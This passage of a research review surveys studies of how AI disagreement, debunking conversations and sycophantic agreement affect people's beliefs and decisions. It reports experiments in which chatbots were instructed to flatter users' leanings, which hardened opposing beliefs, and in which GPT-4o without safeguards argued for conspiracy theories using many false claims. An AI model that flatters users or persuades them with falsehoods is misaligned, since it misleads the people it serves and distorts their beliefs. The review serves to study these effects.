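| Democrats, online | 0.54 | 0.32 | 58% |
| Republicans, policy professionals | 0.52 | 0.18 | 35% |
| Democrats, policy professionals | 0.29 | 0.13 | 45% |

If the effect of disagreement faded faster than the effect of agreement, effects that started equal could become unequal within days. The flat tax results don't show whether this happens. Democrats lost more of the effect than Republicans in the online sample but less among the professionals. The later estimates for the professionals are also too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

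In a 2021 reassessment, Nyhan argued that the backfire effect does not explain why political misperceptions last so long. Corrections generally make beliefs more accurate, but the improvement fades, and people keep hearing the false claim from politicians and media they trust. Even before it fades, a correction may not fully undo the effect of a false claim. Coppock describes an experiment by Emily Thorson in which participants read a false negative claim about a political candidate. Correcting the claim improved their opinion of the candidate, but it remained lower than the opinion of people who had never read the claim.

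Because the effect of a correction can fade, disagreement could influence beliefs less than agreement in practice, even if both are equally powerful at first. If an assistant corrects a user once and then agrees with them every day, the correction wears off while the effect of the agreement is renewed. Repeating the correction might help, but these experiments mostly test a single exposure.

### How far the findings apply to AI assistants

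Coppock limits his claim to persuasive information, meaning facts and arguments that favour a position. He excludes group cues, which tell people who supports what. Learning that Republicans in Congress support a bill usually makes Republicans like it more and Democrats like it less. Democrats may be treating the other party's support as a sign that the bill isn't for them, even though their response looks like a backfire.

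Coppock argues that people can be angry with someone and still be persuaded by them. In the 2019 draft of his book, he imagines a progressive arguing with a conservative uncle at Thanksgiving. The uncle's case for a border wall makes the progressive like the wall slightly less, because it now seems like something that prejudiced people want. But his arguments about security make the progressive slightly more willing to fund other border measures, even as the progressive's liking for him falls from 90 to 8 out of 100.

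The political chatbots that challenged people's views also moderated their attitudes, despite seeming biased. If people associate an AI with the other party, they might react to that association as well as to its arguments. But in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, telling people that ChatGPT was biased against their side weakened its persuasive effect without reversing it.

Most of the experiments on corrections and persuasion used one-way messages from a source the reader had no relationship with. Someone who uses an assistant every day may trust it more than a mock news article or take its disagreement more personally. They can also answer back, ask a different question or close the window. Sides points out that survey experiments make people read information they might otherwise avoid, and that experiments in everyday settings are likely to find smaller effects.

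Some evidence suggests that the format of a persuasive message matters less than one might expect. Argyle et al. (2025) compared four kinds of AI persuasion, including tailored messages and interactive conversations. All four changed political attitudes relative to a control group, but neither tailoring nor conversation did much better than a single generic message. If format matters little, the results for one-way corrections may be a reasonable first guess about what happens when an AI disagrees with someone, though they remain a poor guide to a long relationship with an assistant.

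### A chatbot study that reported entrenchment

One AI experiment appears to show that entrenchment is common. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, had 336 people discuss US defence spending with a chatbot. One version argued for more spending, another for less, and a third was neutral. Participants rated their preferred level of spending from 1 to 8 before and after the conversation. Wise and colleagues report that a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that wanted cuts, and more than half of liberals resisted the one that argued for increases. They conclude that backfires may be more common when an AI appeals to values than when it corrects facts.

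Their figures for how ratings changed give much weaker support for this:

| Participants and chatbot | Raised rating | No change | Lowered rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 conservatives, chatbot for more spending | 48% | 39% | 12% |
| 35 conservatives, neutral chatbot | 26% | 57% | 17% |
| 35 conservatives, chatbot for less spending | 34% | 43% | 23% |
| 62 liberals, chatbot for more spending | 37% | 52% | 11% |
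| 68 liberals, neutral chatbot | 13% | 74% | 13% |
| 46 liberals, chatbot for less spending | 11% | 54% | 35% |

Wise and colleagues counted 32 liberals as backfiring because they argued against the chatbot, sometimes angrily, but these liberals' ratings did not change. They resisted the chatbot, but that is not evidence that they came to want less spending than before. Of the 62 liberals who heard the case for more spending, only 7 lowered their rating, while more than a third moved toward the chatbot's position. Of the 68 who talked with the neutral chatbot, 9 lowered theirs.

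The evidence for a backfire among conservatives is slightly stronger. Twelve of 35 wanted more spending after hearing the case for cuts, compared with 9 of 35 after the neutral conversation. But a difference of three people could easily be due to chance. At least one of the twelve seems to have followed the chatbot's argument to an unexpected conclusion. The chatbot suggested that money from the military budget could go to border security, and the participant, who was worried about illegal immigration, ended up favouring more defence spending.

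These data also allow a rough comparison of the effects of agreement and disagreement, since each partisan chatbot agreed with one side and disagreed with the other. The net shift is the share of people who moved toward the chatbot minus the share who moved away. Compared with the neutral group, agreement increased the net shift by about 26 percentage points and disagreement by about 11. The difference comes entirely from the conservatives who heard the case for cuts, and its standard error is about 17 points, so the results are compatible with disagreement having much less effect than agreement or the same effect.

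Across all participants, the average rating rose by 0.18 points after the case for more spending, but fell by 0.44 after the case for less and by 0.25 after the neutral conversation. Only the case for more spending had a statistically significant effect compared with the neutral conversation.

Wise and colleagues also suggest, mainly from reading the conversations, that people with extreme views were the most likely to become entrenched. Their statistical comparisons can't show whether people at the extremes reacted differently, because they put everyone from "slightly liberal" to "extremely liberal" in one group and did the same for conservatives. Many liberals had also chosen the lowest rating before the conversation, so their ratings could not show any further hardening.

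Wise and colleagues call the study exploratory, and it covered a single issue. They recruited 514 people but dropped 178 because of connection errors, unfinished questionnaires or conversations with fewer than six exchanges. If people annoyed by a chatbot that disagreed with them were more likely to quit, the results would make disagreement look more persuasive than it was. A larger study could test the suggestion about extreme views by measuring participants' views beforehand, tracking who quits and including a no-chat control group.

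## Debunking conversations in which AI disagreement changed beliefs

The clearest evidence that AI disagreement can change beliefs comes from experiments on conspiracy theories, which many psychologists considered almost impossible to correct. In these experiments, an AI argues for several minutes against a theory the participant believes, and belief falls by roughly 7 to 17 points on a 100-point scale. Belief falls much less when the AI contradicts the participant without giving evidence.

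### Three rounds against a conspiracy theory

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) began this line of research with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory in their own words and gave their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The model then received the participant's reasons and rating, with an instruction to talk them out of the belief. After three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes, participants rated the sentence again. A control group talked with the model about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

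Both ratings measure belief in the original theory, so they capture the full change when someone goes from believing it to disbelieving it. The researchers kept only people who rated their theory at 50 or higher, so average belief would probably have fallen somewhat even without the debunking. In the control group, though, it fell by only 1% in one experiment and 3% in the other.

The debunking conversation lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversation in the first experiment (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7) and by 12.3 points more in the second (10.1 to 14.7). In the first experiment, 27.4% of the people who talked about their theory ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

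Costello and colleagues contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and two months. Belief had not measurably changed since the end of the conversation. The estimated change after two months was 0.03 points, and the confidence interval excludes changes larger than about 2.3 points. Even if the 14% who skipped the follow-up had all returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. Political articles, by contrast, typically lose half or more of their effect within ten days.

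People who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world moved by 5.8 points (0.3 to 11.4), less than others did. Those in the top tenth for general belief in conspiracies moved by 9.1 points. So commitment seems to weaken the AI's influence without removing it. The participants were paid survey-takers, though, and people who attend meetings or events about a conspiracy theory may be harder to move.

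A few participants (1.2%) named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra program. The AI's arguments did not lower belief in these conspiracies, a statistically significant difference from their effect on belief in false ones. This is consistent with people responding to the quality of the evidence rather than just deferring to an AI, but the result comes from only about 26 people.

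### Disagreement with and without evidence

Many features of a debunking conversation might change someone's mind. In an experiment with 1,290 people, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (*Just the Facts*, 2026) removed or altered these features one at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Standard debunking | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) |
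| Replies about half as long | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 (8.0 to 15.7) |
| Participants told the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 (5.7 to 12.5) |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) |

Only the last version was clearly weaker than the standard one. The AI still told people that their theory was false, but it relied on analogies, stories and appeals to empathy, such as asking them to think about the victims of 9/11. This experiment had no control group, but in a second one, with 903 people, belief fell by 1.4 points after an unrelated conversation. If the same drift occurred in both experiments, disagreement without evidence lowered belief by only two or three points.

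Rapport seems to matter little. When the AI aimed to inform, it did much less to build rapport than usual, yet belief fell by about the same amount. The version without facts built as much rapport as usual but did little to reduce belief.

The other rows of the table are less conclusive than they look, because each comparison could reliably detect only a difference of at least six or seven points, more than half of the standard effect. Telling people about the AI's aim may therefore have reduced the AI's influence somewhat. The result is compatible with a reduction of about a quarter, which DiGiuseppe and Robison found after warnings of partisan bias.

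*Just the Facts* also checked whether the original result came from the way the researchers measured belief. The sentence participants rated often included their own evidence, so a lower rating might have meant only that they had conceded a detail. With that evidence left out, belief still fell by 13.3 points.

Reactions varied widely around the averages. In the versions that included facts, about 45% of the people who explained their response had not lowered their belief rating. People who lowered their rating usually credited the AI's facts and logic, while the others complained that it was biased or offered too little depth or evidence.

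People may also have moved too little. In the second experiment, the standard conversation lowered average belief from 80.5 to 65.9. Under Bayes' rule, a person who moves that far treats the AI's case as only about twice as probable if the theory is false as if it is true. That is a cautious response to a detailed rebuttal of, say, the claim that the moon landing was faked.

### Answering a person's own reasons, in one message or several

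Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier corrections failed because they didn't address each believer's particular evidence. Later studies partly support this. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, a single message tailored to the participant's theory lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for the full conversation. After allowing for the control group, the message produced an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect (58% to 101%), so most of the effect can occur before the participant replies.

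In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) found that talking with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories much more than reading a generic list of facts. They ran one experiment within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and another after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking with the AI lowered participants' belief in their own theories about the event by 7.0 and 7.5 points. Reading a list of the known facts lowered it by about one point.

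But besides not being tailored, the list gave facts without arguing for a conclusion, and participants couldn't ask questions. A cleaner test would give some participants a rebuttal written for another believer in the same theory. If it worked as well as one written for them, the quality of the argument would matter more than the tailoring.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether some models became more persuasive when given personal information about the participant, such as their initial attitude and their reasons for it. This added only 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5. But models without this information could still read what participants wrote during the conversation and answer their objections. Knowing more about a person in advance therefore adds little, but answering their reasons may still matter.

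Those experiments found a clearer benefit from conversation. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation moved them 2.9 points further. With GPT-4.5, the message moved them 6.9 points and the conversation added 3.6. Argyle and colleagues had found no clear advantage for interactive messages, but their study was smaller. Several rounds of conversation probably help, though one good message seems to produce more than half of the effect.

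### Who people think is disagreeing with them

*AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people change their minds because they regard an AI as neutral or unusually knowledgeable. The 955 participants, who held a conspiracy belief or some other unwarranted belief, all talked with an AI, but some were told it was a human expert. Belief fell both in this group and among those told it was an AI, with no significant difference between them.

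A larger study, *Artificial Influence?*, found that what participants were told about their conversation partner had some influence. Natasha Goel and colleagues recruited 1,690 Americans with at least one false or unsupported belief. All the treated participants talked with GPT-4o, but the researchers described it as ChatGPT, an expert or a fellow survey respondent. Certainty in their beliefs fell in every group, and 29% of participants switched to the accurate view. Compared with the fellow-respondent label, the expert label worked significantly better, but the ChatGPT label didn't.

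These results don't necessarily conflict, because the expert and ChatGPT labels may have nearly the same effect. In both studies, people changed their beliefs even when they didn't think they were talking to an AI.

The effect also depended on the subject. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) reports that the conversations reduced certainty in all the false beliefs associated with Democrats and most of those associated with Republicans, but not in beliefs about the causes of climate change or the safety of COVID-19 vaccines. Such null results are rare in the debunking research. The original experiments lowered belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories by 11.8 points, so the vaccine result doesn't apply to pandemic beliefs in general.

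Debunking conversations with AI change beliefs more when people trust AI, but they also work on people with fairly low trust. *Just the Facts* pooled three experiments with 2,594 people and found that each additional point of trust in AI, on a seven-point scale, was associated with an extra 2.1 points of belief change. People whose trust was one standard deviation below average still changed their beliefs by 10.7 points.

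### Arguing back less

Tomaino found that people argue back less when an AI disagrees with them, which might be another reason AI disagreement changes beliefs. In those experiments, participants who thought their partner was an AI used fewer words such as "but" and "however" and gave fewer reasons for their own position.

The researchers also got participants to argue more, either by telling them that the AI could change its mind or by giving them the goal of persuading it, and the AI lost some of its advantage. This is better evidence that arguing helps people resist the AI than a correlation between the two would be.

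People's reluctance to argue with a machine can't explain most of the debunking effect. If it did, the effect would have been noticeably weaker when participants thought they were talking with a human expert, or when the conversation was presented as a debate, and it wasn't. The expert comparison may be a special case, since people might also see little chance of changing an expert's mind. The simplest reading is that evidence accounts for most of the effect, and that reluctance to argue with a machine adds to it in some settings.

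Less direct evidence is consistent with the AI label having a modest effect. PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality* describes a debate experiment in which people who believed their opponent was an AI changed their opinions more, whether or not they were right. But the researchers didn't assign those beliefs, so the beliefs may not have caused the change. For example, people who were persuaded may have preferred to think that their opponent was a machine.

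### Later events and a fact-checking chatbot

The conversations about the Trump and Kirk shootings had roughly half the effect of the original debunking conversations. Little was known about the gunman's motives in the Trump case, and the AI relied less on evidence and more on urging caution until the facts were clear. AI disagreement can evidently have some effect even when facts are scarce.

It is uncertain whether the debunking conversations made people more careful about the next event. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police arrested another gunman. The odds of thinking that the truth about this second incident would stay hidden were about half as high among people who had earlier talked with the debunking AI. After the Kirk experiment, Costello, Rabb and colleagues asked 872 returning participants about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan. The earlier conversation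 had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about that attack (an estimated change of −0.5 points, with an interval from −3.3 to +2.4). General belief in conspiracies was 3.3 points lower, but the difference was barely statistically significant.

Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) report a more discouraging follow-up in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*. About 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore judged real photographs with misleading captions. One group discussed them with a fact-checking chatbot, which asked questions about the image, the source and the evidence before giving its verdict. Others saw links, read an explanation or received no correction.

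The chatbot improved people's ability to tell true claims from false ones by about a tenth of a standard deviation. A week later this improvement had disappeared, and its users' performance had declined relative to the control group's, most sharply in India and Singapore. In India, performance also declined on claims the chatbot had never discussed.

This experiment mainly tested a skill. Learning to check unfamiliar photographs is harder than remembering why one particular theory is wrong, and participants hadn't chosen claims they already believed. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the two-month result for conspiracy theories, but it is evidence against assuming that a successful correction makes people better at judging the next claim.

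### Voters and policy issues

The UK experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues are by far the largest in this literature, with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated a policy statement from 0 to 100, and the AI tried to move them toward a stance the researchers had chosen in advance. In the average condition, it moved them 9.4 points relative to a control group. It moved people who had initially disagreed with the stance 15.2 points.

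Some participants therefore heard an AI argue for what they already thought, which never happens in conspiracy debunking. If half of the participants initially disagreed with the AI's position, everyone else must have moved by only about 3.6 points. Disagreement would then have had about four times the effect, though much of that gap could be a ceiling effect.

Chatbots also moved voters toward candidates they opposed. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, researchers had more than 2,300 Americans talk for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 election. Harris supporters moved almost 4 points toward Trump after talking with the pro-Trump chatbot, and Trump supporters moved about 2.3 points toward Harris after talking with the pro-Harris one. Chatbots that backed the participant's own candidate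 had little effect, although committed supporters had less room to move in that direction. In Canada and Poland, opposing chatbots moved people by about 10 points.

These effects faded more than those on conspiracy beliefs. The shifts among American voters were weaker after a month, and in the UK between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. The difference might arise because voters keep hearing from parties and the news, whereas few people regularly hear new arguments for a conspiracy theory, but nobody has tested this explanation.

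Evidence again accounted for much of the persuasive effect. Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence raised their effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points but made them less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Models apparently run out of accurate facts when they have to supply many. The false claims themselves didn't seem to add to the effect, since when the researchers told one model to make things up, it produced more falsehoods without becoming significantly more persuasive. An assistant could therefore make fewer false claims without losing much influence.

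Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that speed and volume also explain much of the AI's advantage over people. Their AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters, but after coaching, human experts could match an AI that had to reply at human speed and length. The AI was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. This shows an effect on behavior as well as stated opinions, although giving to a children's charity rarely requires anyone to abandon a belief.

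*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026), by contrast, reports that people stayed partly anchored to their initial opinions even after repeated AI arguments, and that those with more trust in AI were among the most susceptible.

### Why the self-diagnosis replies seemed weaker

It may be wrong to conclude that long conversations change beliefs and short replies don't. The table compares the self-diagnosis experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues with the standard conversation in the first *Just the Facts* experiment.

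| | Self-diagnosis | Conspiracy debunking |
|---|---|---|
| AI's case | Two or three sentences | About 1,200 words, 26 factual claims |
| Subject | A stranger's symptoms | A theory the participant believed |
| Outcome | Confidence in the current answer | Belief in the original claim |
| Average change | −0.09 on a 7-point scale | −10.9 on a 100-point scale |
| Gave up the original view | 45.7% | 16.5% |

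The last row shows that participants abandoned a diagnosis far more often than a conspiracy theory, the reverse of the expected ranking. Much of the apparent contrast arises because people who switched diagnoses rated the new one, while people who gave up a conspiracy theory still rated the old one.

The beliefs also differed in strength. People had little stake in a stranger's diagnosis, whereas someone who starts out 80% sure of a conspiracy theory must drop by more than 30 points to count as having given it up.

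Length alone is a poor explanation for the remaining difference. Halving the length of the AI's replies did not detectably weaken debunking, and the 200-word messages in the UK changed political attitudes. But very short replies usually lack evidence that the person hasn't already considered. The debunking AI also had an unusually easy case to make, because almost all the theories were false and people had spent years collecting evidence against the famous ones. An assistant that tells someone to apologize to a friend has no similar body of evidence to use.

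Paying participants probably makes longer conversations look more effective than they would be otherwise, because it gives people a reason to stay and read. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, 5.1% of people dropped out of the debunking conversation, compared with 0.8% of those who received a single message. Counting everyone who left as unchanged still gave an effect of 12.5 points, but outside a study, people can avoid the conversation entirely. Costello and colleagues thought it unlikely that many entrenched believers would choose to talk with such a chatbot.

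### An AI that argued for the theory

The debunking experiments show that AI disagreement can change beliefs. Most have no group in which the AI supports the participant's belief, so they can't show whether agreement would have had a larger effect. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to making that comparison. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued either for or against it.

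In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, arguments for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguments against it lowered belief by 12.1. The 1.5-point difference was not significant, and its interval (−1.0 to 4.0) rules out any large advantage for the AI that argued for the theory. Participants' belief started at about 55 out of 100, so it had similar room to rise or fall. Ordinary GPT-4o gave similar results.

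The two AIs changed beliefs by the same amount on average, but arguments against the theory moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with only 7% for arguments in favor. Participants still preferred the supporting AI. They found it more collaborative and its arguments stronger, though they considered the two about equally unbiased. As in the quarrel experiments, how much people liked an AI poorly predicted how much it changed their minds.

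The AI arguing for a theory was allowed to make false claims, and about a quarter of its factual claims in the first experiment were false. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments about the theories, most of which were false, arguing for a theory raised belief by just 4.6 points, while arguing against one still lowered it by 11.0. The increase was small partly because the AI sometimes ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to defend.

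These participants were undecided, so neither AI was plainly agreeing or disagreeing with them. People already committed to a belief might welcome support and resist opposition more strongly, but the ceiling effect would make it difficult to test them in the same way. Researchers could instead have some believers talk with a supportive AI and others talk about something else, then compare how well the belief survives a later correction in each group.

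## Thirty decision tasks with a sycophantic adviser

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers told an AI to argue only for or only against what a person thought. An ordinary chatbot usually does some of both, for instance by calling a plan sensible and then mentioning a risk. Conlon and Schwardmann tested how such mixed advice affects decisions. As reported earlier, the ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, even though most of its advice supported what they were already inclined to do.

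### From a first leaning to a final choice

In March 2026, 1,510 US adults each made ten decisions, drawn at random from 30 that economists had used in an earlier study. Some tasks had a correct answer, such as calculating a tax bill, while others depended on preferences, such as choosing how much of $3 to give to a stranger. In 24 of the 30 tasks, the decision could affect somebody's bonus payment.

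After reading each task, participants said which way they were leaning and were then randomly assigned to the ordinary chatbot, the more sycophantic one or no chat. Everyone went through all three conditions over their ten tasks. The chats lasted about three minutes and opened with a prewritten message that described the task and the participant's leaning. Both chatbots ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and their instructions differed by one sentence, which told the more sycophantic one to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

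The main outcome is the gap in final choices described earlier. Let U be the average choice of those who leaned up (toward giving more, say) and D the average of those who leaned down. Then:

change in the gap = (U − D with a chat) − (U − D without a chat)

A negative number means the gap narrowed (convergence), and a positive number means it widened (divergence). Conlon and Schwardmann divided the choices in each task by the no-chat group's standard deviation for that task, to average across tasks measured in dollars, hours and percentages.

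### A worked example with two bags of marbles

In one task, a Red Bag holds 60% red marbles and 40% blue ones, and a Blue Bag holds the reverse. Somebody picks one of the bags, and is twice as likely to pick the Blue Bag. A marble drawn from the chosen bag is red. Participants estimated the probability that it came from the Red Bag, and could earn $3 for an answer within 5 percentage points of the correct one.

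The odds of the Red Bag start at 1 to 2. A red marble has a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5, so the new odds are 0.75 and the correct answer is about 43%.

Suppose that, without advice, one person leans toward the Red Bag and answers 60%, while another leans toward the Blue Bag and answers 30%. A chatbot might remind the first that the Blue Bag was more likely from the start, and the second that a red marble is evidence for the Red Bag. If their answers became 50% and 38%, the gap would shrink from 30 points to 12, and both would be closer to the truth. A chatbot that only repeated each person's own reason might instead push them to 70% and 25%, a gap of 45 points.

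Bringing two people's answers closer together can also make one of them less accurate. If the chatbot left out the starting odds and persuaded both people to answer 60%, they would agree, but the second person would have moved from 13 points below the correct answer to 17 points above it.

### Mostly supportive advice that narrowed the gap

To measure sycophancy, Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 arguments for one choice or another and had a separate AI model record which ones the chatbot raised in each conversation. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Supporting arguments significantly outnumbered opposing ones in 23 of the thirty tasks, and the reverse happened in one. Human raters who checked a sample of 160 conversations agreed with the model's coding 79% of the time and with each other 73% of the time.

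The table compares each chatbot with no chat. Apart from the first row, the figures are in standard deviations.

| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of arguments supporting the leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Choices of people who leaned up | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Choices of people who leaned down | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Gap between their choices | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Gap between their beliefs about the best choice | −0.07 | +0.12 |
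| Error on tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Certainty about the final choice, tasks with a correct answer | +0.16 | +0.17 |
| Certainty about the final choice, other tasks | +0.13 | +0.20 |

Without a chat, the two groups' choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart, so the ordinary chatbot closed about a fifth of the gap. People who leaned up and people who leaned down moved by similar amounts. The more sycophantic chatbot brought choices together clearly less than the ordinary one did, but on average it didn't drive them apart. Under the sycophantic instruction, GPT-4o still narrowed the gap by 0.12, while the newer GPT-5.2 widened it by 0.05, an increase too small to distinguish from zero.

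With the ordinary chatbot, the estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the thirty tasks, and in ten of those the narrowing was statistically significant at the 10% level. The only significant widening (p = 0.054) was in how much participants said they would pay for two bags of coffee. If the chatbot had no effect, about three of the thirty tests would be significant at the 10% level by chance, so the coffee result could easily be a fluke, but ten significant narrowings are too many to be explained by chance.

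Three tasks offered only two choices, which creates a ceiling effect. When Conlon and Schwardmann used certainty ratings instead of choices for these tasks, the overall convergence fell by about a third, to 0.14, but remained statistically significant.

### What the experts predicted

Conlon and Schwardmann also described the experiment to 249 researchers, mostly from economics, psychology and computer science, and asked them to predict the result. Their online listing for the survey, *AI sycophancy and decision-making* (2026), gives a closing date of April 15, about a month before the paper's May draft.

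Most of the experts (84.7%) correctly expected the ordinary chatbot to be sycophantic. Assuming it was, 82.3% predicted it would make choices diverge. Only 10.0% predicted convergence at least as large as the experiment found.

Most of the experts who predicted any convergence seem to have done so for the wrong reason. They expected sycophancy to backfire, perhaps because obvious flattery would make people reconsider. If it had, the more sycophantic chatbot would have produced more convergence, but it produced less. Only 2.4% of the experts predicted both that the ordinary chatbot would bring choices together and that sycophancy would reduce this convergence.

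In the survey, informed researchers who had read a description of all thirty tasks expected sycophancy to do harm. This answers the objection that nobody would expect harm in decisions about marbles and tax bills, but it doesn't make the result more likely to be true.

### More accurate answers and stronger beliefs

On the seven tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's average error by 0.12 standard deviations. It also made them more certain that their final choice was close to the best one, and the smaller error means this extra certainty was partly justified. On the other 23 tasks, the best choice depended on a person's own preferences, so nobody can check whether extra certainty was justified.

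The more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty at least as much, and significantly more on the tasks without a correct answer. The evidence for its effect on accuracy is weaker. Error fell by 0.10 in the simple comparison, but after adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, the reduction was only 0.04 and no longer significant.

Wrong advice can still raise confidence. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions designed so that the AI's advice would be wrong. Participants with access to the AI almost never declined to answer. They were right about a third as often as participants without it, yet their confidence nearly doubled. A rise in certainty after talking with a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that the conversation helped.

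Conlon and Schwardmann also asked a second question about certainty, which measures belief more directly. In the giving task, for example, participants rated how sure they were that the right amount was above $1.50 rather than below it. Because the threshold stayed the same whatever they chose, the answers can be read much like signed belief change.

On this measure, the more sycophantic chatbot did push people who had leaned in opposite directions further apart, by 0.12 standard deviations compared with no chat (95% confidence interval about 0.05 to 0.19). The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.07, but this result is no longer statistically significant after the same adjustments for participants and tasks.

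The more sycophantic chatbot made people surer that their side was right without measurably changing what they did. For example, someone can become more convinced that the right gift is above $1.50 and still give the $2 they had planned. A study that recorded only choices would have missed the harm that the extra sycophancy did to people's beliefs.

### Which parts of the conversation mattered

Conlon and Schwardmann compared the ordinary chatbot's conversations with one another to find out why it produced convergence. The table shows how the gap between people with opposite leanings varied with the content of the chat.

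| Feature of the conversation | Associated change in the gap (standard error) |
|---|---|
| One more supporting argument | +0.32 (0.03) |
| One more opposing argument | −0.24 (0.04) |
| One more checkable fact | −0.09 (0.02) |
| The correct answer appeared in the chat (tasks that have one) | −0.60 (0.24) |
| One more minute of chat | 0.00 (0.06) |
| One more question from the chatbot | 0.00 (0.02) |

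Convergence was greater in conversations with more opposing arguments and more facts. It did not vary with the number of questions the chatbot asked, which counts against the idea that the chatbot worked by prompting people to think for themselves. The result for conversation time is weaker evidence because nearly all the chats lasted between two and a half and four minutes, so the experiment can't show what a much longer one would do.

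Supporting arguments don't seem to have made objections easier to accept. An opposing argument had almost exactly the same effect in conversations that contained more support (a difference of 0.003 for each extra supporting argument, with a standard error of 0.03). Compliments don't seem to have helped either, since the gap was wider in more flattering conversations, by 0.23 for each point on a nine-point scale.

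The first two rows of the table come close to a direct comparison of agreement and disagreement. The change was about a third larger with a supporting argument than with an opposing one. Asymmetric updating predicts a difference in this direction, but the difference is not significant at the usual level (p = 0.09).

These are also correlations, and participants helped shape the conversations. Someone determined to give money away will tell the chatbot why and receive support, while someone wavering will invite objections. Either pattern could make the arguments look more persuasive than they were.

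The randomized comparison between the chatbots helps check whether participants' own firmness explains the correlation. The sycophantic instruction raised the share of supporting arguments by 15 percentage points and left the gap 0.18 standard deviations wider, or about 0.12 for every 10 points. Among the ordinary chatbot's conversations, a 10-point difference in that share also went with a difference of about 0.12 in the gap. The instruction changed the chatbot's tone as well as its arguments, so the match isn't conclusive, but it suggests that firmness doesn't explain most of the correlation. If the relationship is a straight line, advice would stop bringing people together once about 80% of its arguments were supportive.

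The number of arguments can't explain why the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap. It gave more supporting arguments than opposing ones, and each supporting argument seems to have had at least as much effect, so on these figures alone the chatbot should have widened the gap. Something else in the conversations must have narrowed it. Facts may have done so, or people may expect a chatbot to side with them and therefore discount the usual amount of support. Both *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* and Conlon and Schwardmann set out formal models of this second explanation.

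### Convergence without correction

This mostly supportive advice brought people's choices closer together. It would have driven them apart if people had absorbed the chatbot's support and ignored its objections, so they clearly don't disregard everything that counts against their first inclination. But the experiment doesn't show that they weigh support and opposition equally, because the chatbot's objections were probably newer to participants than its support. Someone who leans toward giving money, for example, has usually already thought of a reason to give.

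Some of the convergence may have had causes other than disagreement. In a task about dividing $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, one participant leaned toward savings. The ordinary chatbot agreed and asked whether an 80/20 split would feel better. The participant put $200 in the fund. If they would otherwise have put in nothing, the chatbot moved them toward the fund by suggesting a moderate split, even though it agreed with them.

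The same thing may have happened in a task where three people each had $3 and could pay into a shared fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.2 and divided it equally, so each dollar paid in returned 40 cents to the person who paid it. One participant who leaned toward contributing little talked with the ordinary chatbot, which explained the 60-cent loss but also described contributing 40–50% as a middle ground. That participant contributed $1.61. Another participant with the same leaning contributed nothing after the more sycophantic chatbot praised their instincts.

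Conlon and Schwardmann chose these conversations as illustrations, so the conversations may not be typical. But they show why convergence is a poor measure of correction when there is no right answer. Contributing $1.61 was a mistake for someone who wanted to keep as much money as possible, but reasonable for someone who valued cooperation.

People also follow an AI when its position is arbitrary. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent. For each of several judgment calls, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. Without knowing this, the specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the analytical decisions. Two specialists who began with opposite views would probably have converged if their agents had been assigned the same option.

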